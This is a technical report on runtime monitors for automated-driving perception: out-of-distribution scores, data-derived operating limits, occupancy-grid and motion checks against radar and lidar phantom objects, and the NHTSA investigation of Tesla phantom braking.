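Averaging the error over the whole image can hide a small object. A distant dog that covers 60 by 40 pixels takes up about 0.12% of a 1920 by 1080 image. Even if the error on the dog is 100 times as large as elsewhere, the average rises by only 11%, and a row of leafy trees could easily raise it more. Calculating the error separately for small areas helps, but it also gives the detector more chances to raise a false alarm.

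Reconstruction error can be low for an unfamiliar image if the image is simple. Dense fog, for example, looks like a smooth grey surface, which an autoencoder can rebuild easily even if it has never processed a foggy image. Hodge and colleagues report that reconstruction error is also less accurate near the edge of the training data, and that combining it with the Mahalanobis distance of the compressed code can improve the result.

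### Confidence and energy

A classifier gives each possible class a raw score z and converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. The simplest detector raises an alarm when the highest probability is low. This needs no extra network, but the conversion uses only the differences between the scores and discards their overall level. An energy score keeps it:

E = −ln(Σ e^z)

Suppose a familiar car gets the scores 10, 5 and 5 for "car", "truck" and "bus", while an unfamiliar object gets 3, −2 and −2. The probability of "car" is 98.7% in both cases. The energy is about −10 for the car and −3 for the unfamiliar object, so an energy threshold can separate them where a probability threshold can't.

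Neither score helps if an unfamiliar object produces a strong response, as a picture of a car on a billboard might. Missed objects are even harder to catch this way, because the monitor may have no detection to check for confidence. Low confidence can also have a familiar cause, such as a vehicle sized between a van and a truck.

### Unfamiliar images and actual errors

Two recent experiments, neither on road traffic, tested how well the unfamiliarity of an input predicts a detector's errors. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* used a network that locates the runway in an image taken during landing. The network made an error in 20.2% of 2,212 synthetic test images. An ODD monitor checked the aircraft's position and angles. An out-of-distribution monitor checked four properties of the image: brightness, saturation, edges and entropy, which measures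 how varied the pixel values are. A third monitor compared the raw scores behind each detection with those of correct detections in training.

| Monitor (aviation) | Images rejected | Errors caught |
|---|---|---|
| Position and angles | 20.5% | 23% |
| Four image properties | 19.1% | 20% |
| Raw detection scores | 10.6% | 20% |
| All three | 40.8% | 48% |

A monitor that rejected 19.1% of the images at random would catch about 19.1% of the errors, so the check of image properties was barely better than chance. The check of raw detection scores caught almost twice as many errors as chance would. The three checks together left errors in 10.5% of the images, but rejected another 31.1% in which the network was right.

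The researchers then artificially degraded the images. With light random noise, the out-of-distribution monitor caught every error because it rejected nearly every image, even though the network had located the runway correctly in 68% of them. With moderate frosted-glass blur, the monitor rejected 19% of the images and caught only 16% of the errors. The monitor's four properties respond much more to some changes than to others, and the size of the response doesn't match how much the change harms the network.

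*Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch, 2026) tested monitors on 2,693 everyday photographs of people. Each monitor had to recognise the photographs in which a standard object detector had missed at least one person. The measure was AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen photograph with a missed person gets a worse score than a randomly chosen one without. Chance is 50%. Three out-of-distribution detectors achieved 52.5 to 54.3%, presumably because the missed people appeared in ordinary photographs.

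The team's own monitor achieved 92.9%. It compares the object detector's features with those of DINO, a general-purpose vision model, and treats a large mismatch as a sign that the detector missed a person. With the threshold set to reject 5% of the good images, the object detector found 84.5% of the people in the remaining images, compared with 64.3% without a monitor and at most 65.5% with any of the three out-of-distribution detectors. The comparison is somewhat unfair, as Zimmermann and colleagues acknowledge, because their monitor was trained on examples of missed people and the other three were not.

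The new monitor's advantage shrank on unfamiliar images, such as sketches, cartoons and scenes in bad weather. It raised the share of people found from 29.1% to 34.2% on average, while a nearest-neighbour detector raised it to 32.8%. On sketches, two of the three out-of-distribution detectors did better than the new monitor. Unfamiliarity is therefore a more useful warning when the images are unusual, but catching ordinary misses requires a monitor that has learned from the detector's mistakes.

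### Thresholds in rain

Every score needs a threshold, and engineers usually set it using the data they have. *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (Patel and Jung, 2026) tests how well such a threshold works in new conditions, using lidar data recorded while driving. Four separately trained networks detect cars, and the system rejects a detection if their estimates of its position and size differ too much or their confidence that a car is there is too low. These scores measure uncertainty rather than how unfamiliar the input is, but out-of-distribution scores depend on a threshold in the same way.

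The researchers chose a confidence threshold in clear weather so that, averaged over the lidar frames, at most 10% of the accepted detections would be wrong. The measured share was 9% in clear weather and 17% in rain. The AUROC alone would not have revealed this problem, because the score separated right from wrong detections at least as well in rain (86%) as in clear weather (84%). But wrong detections were more common in the rain recordings and were distributed differently across the frames. The rain recordings also came from different places with different traffic, so rain may not be the only cause.

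With a different dataset and detector, the disagreement score separated right from wrong detections better, but the old threshold accepted about 25% of the wrong detections, up from 8%. The four networks generally agreed more closely in the new setting, so the old threshold was too high to catch unusual disagreement.

Stricter thresholds also rejected correct detections. When a transferred threshold still kept wrong detections below 1%, it accepted at most 29% of the correct ones, so the planner would not have received most of the cars that the networks had found.

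These results treat each frame as independent evidence, although successive frames show many of the same cars. When Patel and Jung counted whole recordings instead, the data could not show whether any threshold met the 1% limit. Even without a single wrong detection, the test would need at least

ln(0.025) / ln(0.99) ≈ 368 recordings

in each condition. Each test had only 9 to 12 recordings in rain.

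Camera detectors have a similar problem. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) discusses two earlier studies that set thresholds on familiar data and kept them for shifted data. It concludes that neither can guarantee a miss rate in the new conditions. In one of the studies, recalibration made the confidence scores more accurate in fog, but the detector still located objects less accurately.

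### Operating limits derived from data

Engineers can record measurable conditions, such as temperature and speed, and derive the operating limits from them instead of scoring raw images. The simplest way is to draw a boundary around all the recorded points. A convex hull is the tightest such boundary without dents or holes, but it can be too wide. For example, if a fleet has driven at −15 to −8 °C and at 5 to 30 °C, the hull runs from −15 to 30 °C. It includes temperatures near freezing, when wet roads can turn to ice, even though the fleet has never driven in them.

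Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, place a small zone of influence around each recorded point instead. A new condition has an affinity to each point of

αᵢ = exp(−dᵢ²/2)

where dᵢ² has the same form as the Mahalanobis formula but measures the distance to that one point, with its own scale. The method combines the affinities as

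α = 1 − (1 − α₁)(1 − α₂)…

and counts the condition as inside the limits if α is above a threshold. One recorded point with d² = 4 gives an affinity of 0.14, while ten such points give 0.77. Many weak matches can therefore add up, which can push the limits too far outwards next to a dense cluster of data.

The team tested the method on data for a system that prevents collisions between aircraft. When they removed one region from the recorded data, a convex hull accepted 54.7% of the test points from that region, while the new method accepted 4.2%. The new method's share fell to 0.55% when the team also marked points in the region as forbidden.

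Elsewhere, the limits were conservative. The threshold was meant to exclude at most 10% of conditions like the recorded ones. More than 99% of the test points that the method accepted were valid, but it accepted only 59% of all valid points for vertical manoeuvres and 46% for horizontal ones, because the recordings did not cover large parts of the permitted range.

Christensen and colleagues stress that such limits show where data are dense, not what is safe. If a road fleet had often driven too fast in fog without crashing, its limits would include doing so. An expert would have to remove such unsafe conditions and add safe ones that the fleet had not yet met. The method also works only with conditions that the engineers chose to measure, so it can reveal an unexpected combination of those conditions but not a condition they did not measure.

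### Linking errors to named conditions

A distance score tells an engineer that something is unusual but not what. Salvi, Trapp and Weiss (2025), in *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*, built a monitor that gives its reasons in terms of weather, road type, time of day, and image properties such as brightness and contrast. It uses fuzzy logic, in which a scene can belong to a group to a degree between 0 and 1. Each group has a typical example, and the degree of membership is

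μ = 1 / (1 + D²/σ²)

where D is the distance from the typical example and σ describes the spread of the group. A scene at D = σ has a membership of 0.5, and one at D = 3σ has 0.1. A rule for each group then predicts whether the object detector will miss something.

The method formed ten groups from 6,127 images in the driving dataset BDD100K and linked two of them to unreliable detection. One covered clear nights and the other overcast days, both on city streets and with particular values of brightness and contrast. The researchers wrote both into an example ODD as exceptions, which is a useful way to turn errors into written limits that a person can question. However, the exceptions list the exact values of each group's typical example, such as a brightness of 111.2. Hardly any real image will match them all, so a working ODD monitor would need ranges.

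The monitor was much less useful as an alarm on the road. The detector missed at least one object in about 41% of the test images within the example ODD. The monitor caught these errors in 1.75% of all images and raised false alarms in 1.4%. A random monitor caught errors in 20% of the images but raised false alarms in 24%. Salvi and colleagues attribute the small gain to the ODD, which already excludes the unreliable groups and so leaves little to improve. That explanation is hard to accept, because the detector still made errors in about two out of five images within the ODD.

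The tests also covered dangerous misses, in which the detector overlooked a stopped car ahead. The fuzzy monitor caught none of them. A neural network caught most, but needlessly rejected 77% of the images. The test data contained only about ten such misses, too few to rank the monitors reliably. All the monitors checked the same detector, but their combined totals of caught and uncaught errors differ, so even the larger differences between monitors are approximate.

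### The case for and against these detectors

The main argument for out-of-distribution detection is that it can respond to dangers nobody has listed. For example, it might raise an alarm at a flooded underpass, even if the ODD has no attribute for water, because the road reflects the sky, unlike dry asphalt.

One objection is that no agreed boundary separates familiar from unfamiliar conditions. A street may be familiar in brightness but unfamiliar in content, and each method draws the boundary differently. Developers can set the boundary by choosing what share of familiar conditions the monitor may wrongly exclude, as Christensen and colleagues do with 10%. This makes the choice explicit and repeatable, but it does not control how many dangerous conditions the monitor accepts.

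Confident errors are a more serious objection, because a monitor that relies on the perception model's own features or scores can fail on the same inputs. A second, independently trained model helps, as the experiment with DINO shows, but it does not remove the problem. In the bad-weather photographs, the detector still missed 28.6% of the people in the images that the DINO-based monitor accepted. Hodge and colleagues regard inputs that look familiar but differ in meaning as an open challenge for the whole field.

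Patel and Jung propose testing thresholds separately in each new condition, since they can fail there. That is good advice for rain, which engineers can name, record and test, but it can't work for conditions nobody has thought of, which are the main reason to install an out-of-distribution detector. The detector's miss rate in such conditions remains unknown, so a low score should never override a written limit or an alarm from another monitor.

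The objections matter less when engineers use the detector to select recordings for later study. A false alarm then takes a few minutes of a reviewer's time instead of causing an unnecessary stop, and the reviewer can tell a floodlit road from a snowy one. If the reviewer finds a real gap, engineers can add training data or write a new limit for a rule-based monitor to check on every later trip.

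## Phantom objects: how they arise and how they are checked

An out-of-distribution detector is of little use against many phantom objects because they look ordinary. For example, when a radar echo from a car bounces off a metal barrier, the resulting phantom moves like a car. A monitor needs evidence of whether anything solid is at that particular place on the road. Other sensors, earlier measurements and the laws of motion can supply this evidence, but each works against only some kinds of phantom.

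### Reflections

Radar calculates an object's position as if the wave travelled in a straight line. If the wave bounced off a barrier on the way, the radar puts the object in the wrong place.

Suppose a car is driving 40 metres ahead in the same lane, and a metal barrier runs parallel to the road three metres to the right. Some of the radar's energy reaches the car by way of the barrier and returns by the same route. The radar then reports a second car at the mirror image of the first, 40 metres ahead and six metres to the right:

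distance = √(40² + 6²) ≈ 40.4 m, direction = arctan(6/40) ≈ 8.5° to the right

This phantom is three metres behind the barrier and keeps level with the real car. On a straight road it does little harm if the software knows there is no lane there. On a bend, the barrier curves across the line of sight, so a mirror image can appear straight ahead. Software that assumes the vehicle will continue straight may then brake for it.

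A radar wave can also bounce back and forth between two vehicles. If a lorry is 30 metres ahead and the gap is closing at 5 m/s, a wave that makes the round trip twice produces a phantom 60 metres ahead with a closing speed of 10 m/s. The lorry is closer than the phantom, so the automated vehicle would normally respond to the lorry first.

Lidar has the same problem with glass and polished surfaces. If a pulse reflects off a glass wall 10 metres away and then hits a pedestrian five metres from the glass, the lidar reports a point 15 metres away in the original direction, which is five metres behind the wall. Enough of these points form a pedestrian-shaped phantom. People can also create phantoms on purpose, so designers of monitors can't assume that phantoms will be rare or short-lived.

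Some reported obstacles are real but not in the way. Many radars measure height poorly, so a steel bridge over the road can register as a stationary vehicle in the lane. Whether this counts as a phantom depends on the definition, since the bridge exists, but the automated vehicle still brakes for something it could safely drive under.

### Spray, shadows and software errors

A lidar pulse can return from anything that scatters enough light, including spray behind a lorry or exhaust in cold weather. Buerkle, Oboril and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Perception*, found that spray behind a car caused some of their lidar monitor's false reports. They consider this minor because the vehicle would only stay slightly farther from the car in front. That is reasonable when the vehicle is following another, but less so when wind blows the spray into the next lane.

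Lidar points from the road surface can produce phantom objects. *HALO* (2025), a study of an autonomous racing car, describes a lidar system that removes ground points and groups the rest into objects. If the threshold for an object is too low, the system treats a few ground points that the filter failed to remove as an obstacle, but if it is too high, the system may miss another car on the track.

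Cameras produce phantoms when flat patterns resemble solid things. The sharp-edged shadow of a bridge can look like the back of a dark vehicle, and a person pictured life-size on a bus can look like a pedestrian.

Tracking can also create phantom objects, because a tracker keeps an object on its list for a while after the last detection (one second in the software that *ADPerf* examined). If a car ahead turns off the road and detections stop, the tracker may keep moving the car's track straight ahead for that second. At 50 km/h, the track would move almost 14 metres.

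The word "phantom" has a wider meaning in some of the literature. *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) includes real objects with the wrong label, such as a pedestrian the system reports as a cyclist. The narrower meaning is more useful here, because a check for empty space can't find a labeling mistake when the space is occupied.

### The occupancy grid

The most direct check is whether another sensor detects free space where the object is supposed to be. An occupancy grid makes this comparison possible by dividing the area around the vehicle into square cells, often 20 to 50 centimetres wide, and giving each cell a probability of being occupied.

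When a lidar beam returns from a wall 50 metres away, the grid cell at 50 metres becomes more likely to be occupied. The cells in front of it become less likely to be occupied, because the light passed through them. The beam gives no information about the cells behind the wall, so their values don't change. If the camera reports a car 30 metres away in that direction, the grid contradicts it, but the grid provides no evidence for or against a car at 60 metres.

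Buerkle, Geissler and colleagues (2021), in *Fault-Tolerant Perception for Automated Driving*, turned this into two short rules. They mark the cells that each reported object covers, with a small margin for measurement errors, and calculate

η = the highest occupancy probability among the cells that the object covers

The monitor classifies a reported object as a phantom if η is below 0.8, as it is for a car whose cells have occupancy probabilities of at most 0.3. To find missed objects, the monitor checks each cell that no reported object covers. It raises an alarm if the cell's occupancy probability is above 0.8, because perception has probably missed something there.

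The rule for phantoms can misclassify real objects if unobserved cells start at 0.5, which is the usual choice. A car behind a van may then have η = 0.5 only because no beam reached it, and the monitor would classify it as a phantom. A safer rule needs a separate result for "not observed", like the "unknown" result of an ODD monitor.

### When an absent return is evidence

Silence from a sensor means that a place is empty only if the sensor would have responded to an object there. Engineers can check this for each reported object:

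- **Line of sight.** A lidar on the roof can look over a low guardrail and show that there is no car behind it, but it can't look through a concrete wall.
- **Spacing of the beams.** With 0.2 degrees between beams, neighbouring beams are 21 centimetres apart at 60 metres. About eight of them would hit the back of a car 1.8 metres wide, while a thin post could fit between two.
- **Surface.** A black or mirror-like car body may send back too little light to register.
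- **Condition of the sensor.** In fog or behind a dirty window, a lidar can lose the object along with everything else at that distance.

A lidar beam that passes through an object's reported position and returns from something farther away is better evidence that the object is a phantom than a beam that doesn't return. The return shows that the lidar was working in that direction and that the light had a clear path. A missing return could mean open sky, a wet road or a black car.

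At short range, a lack of lidar returns can be strong evidence that a detected object is a phantom. Buerkle, Oboril and colleagues found more than two lidar points on over 99.8% of the relevant objects in a public driving dataset from Lyft. The few objects without any points were completely hidden.

Radar is less suitable for proving that a place is empty, because pedestrians return weak echoes and some radar software discards echoes from stationary objects. A camera can help if it shows an unbroken lane marking running through the place where the radar reports a car.

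### Motion, persistence and other viewpoints

The next check is whether the object moves in a physically possible way. Buerkle, Geissler and colleagues predict where each object should be in the next measurement from its last position, speed and heading, assuming constant acceleration and turn rate. Their monitor raises an alarm if the object is too far from its predicted position, turns impossibly fast, or accelerates or brakes harder than 7 m/s².

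With measurements every 0.1 seconds and a margin for a typical error of 1 m/s in each speed, the smallest sudden change that the acceleration rule can detect is

7 × 0.1 + √2 × 1 ≈ 2.1 m/s

An object that stands still in one measurement and moves at 5 m/s in the next, 0.1 s later, would need an acceleration of 50 m/s², so it fails the motion check. Random detector errors often fail this way because they appear in one place and then in another. The mirror image of a car passes because it copies the motion of a real car. A stale track passes even more easily because the tracker moves it using much the same kind of prediction as the monitor.

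The simplest check is whether a detection persists across frames. Suppose a detector reports a real object in 90% of frames and, through random errors, a phantom at a given empty place in 10%. If the errors are independent, a rule that requires three detections in a row lets through only 0.1% of phantoms, but a real object has only a 73% chance of passing in its first three frames. Requiring at least three detections in five frames raises the real object's chance to 99.1%, but also raises the phantom's to 0.9%. Like a residual test, either rule adds a delay.

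The rule should count fresh detections, not the track's age, because otherwise a stale track would look more trustworthy the longer it survived. Counting detections doesn't help against a reflection that appears in every frame.

A sensor in another place can often show whether an object is real. The position of the mirror image in the barrier depends on where the radar, the barrier and the car are, so a roadside radar on a bridge would not put a phantom in the same spot. Other vehicles can send their observations by radio, but they would have to include the areas they found empty as well as the objects they detected. The absence of the suspicious car from a list of objects is weak evidence on its own, because the sender may never have had a view of that place. Errors in the sender's position and the age of the message can also shift the reported positions by a few metres. Most roads have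 no roadside sensors or connected vehicles that could provide this check.

The movement of other traffic gives similar evidence without a radio link. If the car ahead drove straight through the spot where an object is now detected a second ago, nothing large was standing there then. Something may have fallen off that car since, so this evidence loses value quickly.

The table applies the four checks to five kinds of phantom.

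| Phantom | Free space | Possible motion | Persistence | Another viewpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Radar echo off a barrier** | Catches it if another sensor can view the place | Misses it | Misses it | Usually catches it |
| **Spray or exhaust** | Radar may catch it; a second lidar probably won't | Catches it if the shape jumps about | Catches short puffs only | May report the same cloud |
| **Shadow that looks like a vehicle** | Lidar catches it | Misses it | Misses it | Catches it if it isn't another camera |
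| **Random detector error** | Catches it | Often catches it | Catches it | Catches it |
| **Stale track** | Catches it once the place is in view | Misses it | Catches it if the rule counts detections | Catches it |

### Estimating whether the object exists

The checks can disagree, and a monitor then has to weigh them. A common method is to calculate the odds that the object exists. Each piece of evidence multiplies the odds by a likelihood ratio:

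likelihood ratio = probability of this evidence if the object exists / probability if it doesn't

If a radar reports a car in 90% of frames when one is present and in 10% when the place is empty, a detection has a likelihood ratio of 0.9/0.1 = 9 for a real car. If a lidar finds free space in 5% of cases when a car is present and in 95% when the place is empty, a free-space observation has a likelihood ratio of 0.05/0.95 = 1/19. The calculation below starts from even odds that a car is present.

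| Evidence | Ratio | Odds that the object exists | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| Radar detection | 9 | 9 to 1 | 90% |
| Another radar detection | 9 | 81 to 1 | 98.8% |
| Lidar finds free space | 1/19 | 4.3 to 1 | 81% |

According to this calculation, the object probably exists despite the lidar's contradictory reading. The result depends heavily on the lidar's condition. If fog makes the lidar miss 60% of real cars at that distance, the ratio for free space becomes 0.60/0.95, or about 0.63, so the odds fall only from 81 to 51 and the probability is still 98%. If a van blocks the view, the ratio is 1 and the lidar correctly has no influence on the result.

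The starting odds matter too. Stationary cars in the fast lane of a motorway are rare, so an engineer might start from odds of 1 to 1,000. Two radar detections would then raise the probability to only 7.5%, and the vehicle might not react to a car that had broken down there. Starting from even odds avoids this by giving a first detection a lot of weight, but it does the same for phantoms. Engineers can't settle this choice by calculation, because it depends on how much unnecessary braking they will accept to avoid hitting a rare obstacle.

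A detector's confidence score can't simply replace a likelihood ratio. *MirrorGuard* (2026), which tests a filter against phantoms from mirror reflections, reports a phantom in real lidar recordings that a detector classified as a car with confidence of up to 0.705. The real objects in the detector's view had a median score of 0.70. A score threshold high enough to remove that phantom from every scan would also have removed about half the real objects.

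### Ten echoes of one reflection

Multiplying the ratios is correct only if the pieces of evidence are independent given whether the object exists. Two radar detections of the same reflection are not independent, because the barrier and the real car that cause it are still there a tenth of a second later. A phantom that has appeared once will therefore very probably appear again.

If the phantom is as likely to reappear as a real car, the likelihood ratio for another detection is 0.9/0.9 = 1, and the odds that the object is real shouldn't change. A monitor that keeps multiplying the odds by 9 assigns an ever higher probability to an object that doesn't exist. The table shows both calculations after a single free-space observation.

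| Radar detections | If the monitor treats them as independent | If all come from one reflection |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32% | 32% |
| 2 | 81% | 32% |
| 3 | 97.5% | 32% |
| 5 | 99.97% | 32% |

At ten measurements per second, five detections take less than half a second. The 81% in the earlier example holds only if the two radar detections have separate causes. If they are two echoes of one reflection, the object probably isn't there.

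Real cases lie between the two columns. If a phantom reappears in 80% of frames, each further detection has a ratio of 0.9/0.8 = 1.125, and five detections bring the probability to 43%. Engineers can measure the reappearance rate from recordings with known phantoms, though it will differ between a long barrier and a single road sign.

A simpler precaution is to limit how much any one sensor can contribute, however many detections it reports. Another is to give extra weight to detections made after the geometry has changed, for example when the vehicle has moved 20 metres or the real car has changed lanes. By then a reflection will often have shifted or disappeared, while a solid object will be where it was predicted to be. The monitor can also test for reflections directly by mirroring every tracked car in the known barriers and checking whether the suspicious object lies at one of these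 positions. This test can be dangerous because it might dismiss a real car that happens to be at one of them.

The same caution applies to lidar scans that show free space. A black car that returns no light in one scan will probably return none in the next, so ten empty scans are not ten independent reasons to delete the car from the object list.

### The lightweight monitor of 2021

Buerkle, Geissler and colleagues at Intel wanted a monitor simple enough to run on the modest processors that manufacturers can certify for safety functions. They combined the occupancy grid with the motion check. In the CARLA driving simulator, they took the correct list of objects, changed some positions and speeds, and measured how many of these errors the monitor found. They used two scenes, a residential street with pedestrians crossing at random and an urban junction with both pedestrians and vehicles.

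The targets came from driving situations. An error of about one metre can put a car in the wrong lane or a pedestrian on the wrong side of the kerb, and 3 m/s is a typical difference in speed between a standing pedestrian and a moving one. The tests reached two of the three targets.

| Error | Design target | Smallest error that the monitor found reliably |
|---|---|---|
| Lasting position error | 1 m | 0.7 m with cells of 0.5 m; 0.4 m with cells of 0.2 m |
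| Brief speed error | 3 m/s | 2 m/s |
| Lasting speed error | 3 m/s | 6 m/s |

The brief speed error closely matches the 2.1 m/s from the formula. A lasting speed error is harder to find because the speed never jumps, so the monitor can detect it only after the object drifts from its predicted position.

On an Intel Atom processor, modest hardware of the kind intended for the monitor, the grid check took 18 milliseconds on average and the motion check took 13. The grid check raised no false alarms as long as the random error in the positions stayed below about 0.3 metres. With real lidar data from nuScenes, the monitor found about 90% of the larger position errors. It missed the rest because other objects hid the real ones from the lidar.

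None of these figures is a detection rate for phantoms, because the team did not add any. A displaced object resembles a phantom at its reported position and a missed object at its true position, but the monitor detected displacement mainly through the missed object, when lidar points appeared outside every reported object. It worked reliably only for errors that moved an object farther away. The team had tested the grid on phantoms in an earlier study and regarded phantoms as a comfort problem, "not considered to be safety-critical". This understates the risk on a motorway, where hard braking can cause a rear-end collision.

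### The hierarchical monitor of 2022

Buerkle, Oboril and colleagues found that removing lidar points on the road surface was harder in practice than they had assumed for the 2021 monitor, so they designed their next monitor to address the problem. It scores how likely each lidar point is to belong to an obstacle, based on the point's height above the road and how steeply the surface rises there. The monitor keeps every point that scores above 0.9. It keeps points between 0.5 and 0.9 only if they are supported by a neural network that detects objects in the lidar data, a camera network that labels each pixel, or both. It removes all other points before building its occupancy grid.

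With this order, the neural networks can only add doubtful points, so an object that stands clearly above the road stays in the grid even if it is unlike anything in the training data.

In tests on recorded drives from the Lyft dataset, the monitor missed 4 of 3,046 objects, a recall of 99.87%. The tests counted only objects on the road within 36 metres ahead and 8.5 metres to the side. All four missed objects were largely hidden behind other cars that the monitor had found. The monitor also made 59 false reports, mostly from roadside plants, overhanging branches and spray. Its precision, the share of reports that were right, was 98.1%.

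The 36-metre distance limits what these figures cover, because a vehicle can stop within it only from 54 km/h or less, assuming the half-second delay and 4 m/s² of braking used earlier for lidar range.

The paper also gives a false alarm rate below 2%, which is the share of reports that were wrong, not a rate per hour or per kilometre. If a vehicle had three relevant objects around it on average and processed ten frames per second, 1.9% would mean a false report about every two seconds, although many of them would concern the same bush in successive frames.

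In a final test, the team combined the monitor with PointPillars, a widely used neural network that detects objects in lidar data. They varied the minimum confidence at which PointPillars reported an object.

| Confidence threshold | Missed objects, detector alone | Missed objects, with monitor | Phantoms, detector alone | Phantoms, with monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 18 | 4 | 224 | 179 |
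| 0.2 | 20 | 4 | 115 | 124 |
| 0.3 | 34 | 4 | 45 | 85 |
| 0.5 | 90 | 4 | 9 | 62 |
| 0.8 | 542 | 4 | 0 | 58 |

The monitor was very good at finding missed objects, but it helped against phantoms only at the lowest threshold. At a threshold of 0.5, the detector and monitor together produced almost seven times as many phantoms as the detector alone, because the monitor added its own false reports.

Even at 0.1, most of the detector's 224 phantoms remained. The monitor produced 58 false reports when the detector had none. If it added no more than that at the lowest threshold, at least 121 of the remaining 179 came from the detector. This is not very surprising, because PointPillars and the monitor used the same lidar data, so both received real points from a cloud of spray or a bush. Some of the supposed phantoms may also have been real objects that were unlabelled in the dataset.

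### Newer filters

Recent work targets particular kinds of phantom closer to their source. *Ghost-FWL* (2026) trains a network to recognise and remove lidar reflections at glass, using recordings from a full-waveform lidar. An ordinary lidar reduces each returning pulse to one or a few distances, while a full-waveform lidar records how the strength of the returning light changes over time. An object detector reported 67.9% of the reflections as pedestrians before filtering and 1.34% afterwards.

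That is about a 50-fold reduction, but the test used the same arrangement of sensors as the training data. The rate also covers only reflections, so a filter that deleted everything behind glass would achieve 0% while also removing any real pedestrian there.

*MirrorGuard* tested whether a filter could suppress phantoms without losing real objects. The filter removes suspicious lidar points before they reach Autoware, an open-source driving system. Without the filter, one detector reported the phantom as a car in 13 of 216 real scans that contained one, and another detector did so in 4. With the filter, neither did so in any scan. The first detector found 3,296 real objects without the filter and still found 3,275 of them with it, a loss of 0.6%.

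The small number of phantom cars, 13 in 216, makes the unfiltered system look better than it was. Autoware's planner stops for any obstacle in its path, whatever its class, and a simpler grouping method turned the phantom points into obstacles. A phantom check therefore has to cover everything that can make the planner brake, including objects that no network has recognised as a car or a person.

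*Check Your Blind Spots* (2026) uses another approach, which quickly drafts a list of the objects in a camera image and then re-examines the evidence for those that affect the planner's decision. This saves computation, since a phantom far from the vehicle's path doesn't need checking. The method also looks for missed objects in places where one would change the decision. In one example, the draft had a single oversized box around several distant vehicles, and the planner braked hard. After re-examining that part of the image, the method replaced the box with one for each vehicle, and the planner kept its speed. This is a single scene, so it doesn't show how often the method corrects such errors.

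### The investigation of Tesla's phantom braking

The largest public record of unexplained braking concerns driver assistance. On 16 February 2022, NHTSA opened investigation PE22002 into the 2021 and 2022 Tesla Model 3 and Model Y. The *ODI Resume* (2022) reports 354 complaints and no crashes in nine months among an estimated 416,000 vehicles. Drivers wrote that their cars braked without warning at motorway speed, sometimes repeatedly on one trip.

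NHTSA closed the case on 29 June 2026 without requiring any action from Tesla. By then it covered 695,000 vehicles. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026) lists 1,182 reports to the agency and 25,731 to Tesla, for a total of 25,900 after removing duplicates. The reports involved adaptive cruise control, Autopilot or Full Self-Driving. Automatic emergency braking, which works separately and sounds a warning, was not part of the alleged defect.

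In a typical complaint, the car lost 10 to 20 mph (16 to 32 km/h) within one to three seconds. Losing 10 mph in three seconds is a mild deceleration of 1.5 m/s², but losing 20 mph in one second is 8.9 m/s², close to the maximum for a car on a dry road. Drivers usually pressed the accelerator to override the braking, and the cars did not stop completely. NHTSA identified no collisions.

The danger of such braking depends on the vehicle behind. If a car loses 15 mph over two seconds, the gap to a follower at constant speed shrinks by 6.7 metres, then by another 6.7 metres in each further second. After those two seconds, a follower that started 45 metres back has more than five seconds left to react, while one that started 10 metres back has half a second. NHTSA concluded that the loss of distance had not been large enough to lead to a collision, and closed the case because of the "low demonstrated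 hazard to drivers".

This conclusion doesn't transfer easily to a driverless vehicle. The Tesla drivers did the free-space check themselves, and ended most of these events by pressing the accelerator after seeing that the road was clear. A driverless vehicle would brake until its own software dropped the phantom object.

"Phantom braking" does not necessarily involve a phantom object. Many drivers reported sunny conditions and shadows on the road, which fits a camera mistaking a shadow for an obstacle. But a car can also slow down because it misreads a speed limit or expects a vehicle in the next lane to move into its lane, and NHTSA does not say how many of the cases involved a phantom object.

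Tesla's removal of radar in mid-2021 may have made phantom braking more common, because a second type of sensor can reveal the error when a camera system mistakes a shadow for a car. NHTSA found that some of the behaviour in Tesla's complaint and field data coincided with the removal, and the trend in complaints to NHTSA began that November. The timing doesn't prove that the removal was the cause, since complaints also rose around a recall, the opening of the investigation and several media reports. Publicity can prompt drivers to report events they would otherwise have ignored.

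Tesla released two software updates in February and March 2022 that targeted unexpected deceleration. Reports of it later fell to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and 3 in the first half of 2026. The updates probably contributed to such a steep decline, although owners may also have grown used to the braking or stopped reporting it. The figures don't show how often the cars still brake when nothing is there, and fewer false reactions could also result from a system becoming slower to react to real obstacles.

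Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026) reports that NHTSA announced the closure on 2 July 2026. The agency said that closing the case did not mean it had ruled out a safety defect, and it can act again if new evidence appears.

Complaints about unexplained braking extend beyond Tesla's cruise control. *Drivers in France take legal action over ‘phantom braking’* (Topalidou, 2026) reports that eleven drivers filed a legal complaint because cars with automatic emergency braking had suddenly stopped without warning. In July 2026, the French transport ministry was investigating possible software or sensor faults and had not established a cause.

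### Two fatal stops on US freeways

Two fatal crashes that became known soon after the closure look at first like the collisions that NHTSA had not found. On 6 October 2025, at about 9:25 pm, a Tesla Model 3 had stopped in the centre lane of Interstate 4 in Seminole County, Florida. A lorry clipped it and pushed it into a second lorry, killing the 43-year-old driver. On 31 October, just after 3 am, a pickup truck ran into the back of another stationary Model 3 on Loop 202 in Mesa, Arizona, and its driver also died.

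The connection with driver assistance became public on 31 August 2026, when Electrek matched news of the crashes to Tesla's filings with NHTSA. *A second Tesla driver died stopped on a freeway with Autopilot/Self-Driving on* (Lambert, 2026) reports that the Mesa filing lists driver assistance as "Verified Engaged" and the car's speed as 0 mph, in clear weather. *Tesla driver who died when his car stopped on highway* (Lambert, 2026) reports that state troopers in Florida could not say why that car had stopped. TechRadar's *Tesla Autopilot and FSD face fresh scrutiny after two fatal freeway crashes* notes that the filings cover systems engaged within 30 seconds of the impact.

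No published evidence links either stop to a phantom object. Tesla redacted the crash narrative, the software version and the operating area in both filings (Popa, 2026, *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes*). It is equally possible that a driver fell asleep or became ill, because a driver assistance system may stop the car when nobody responds to its alerts.

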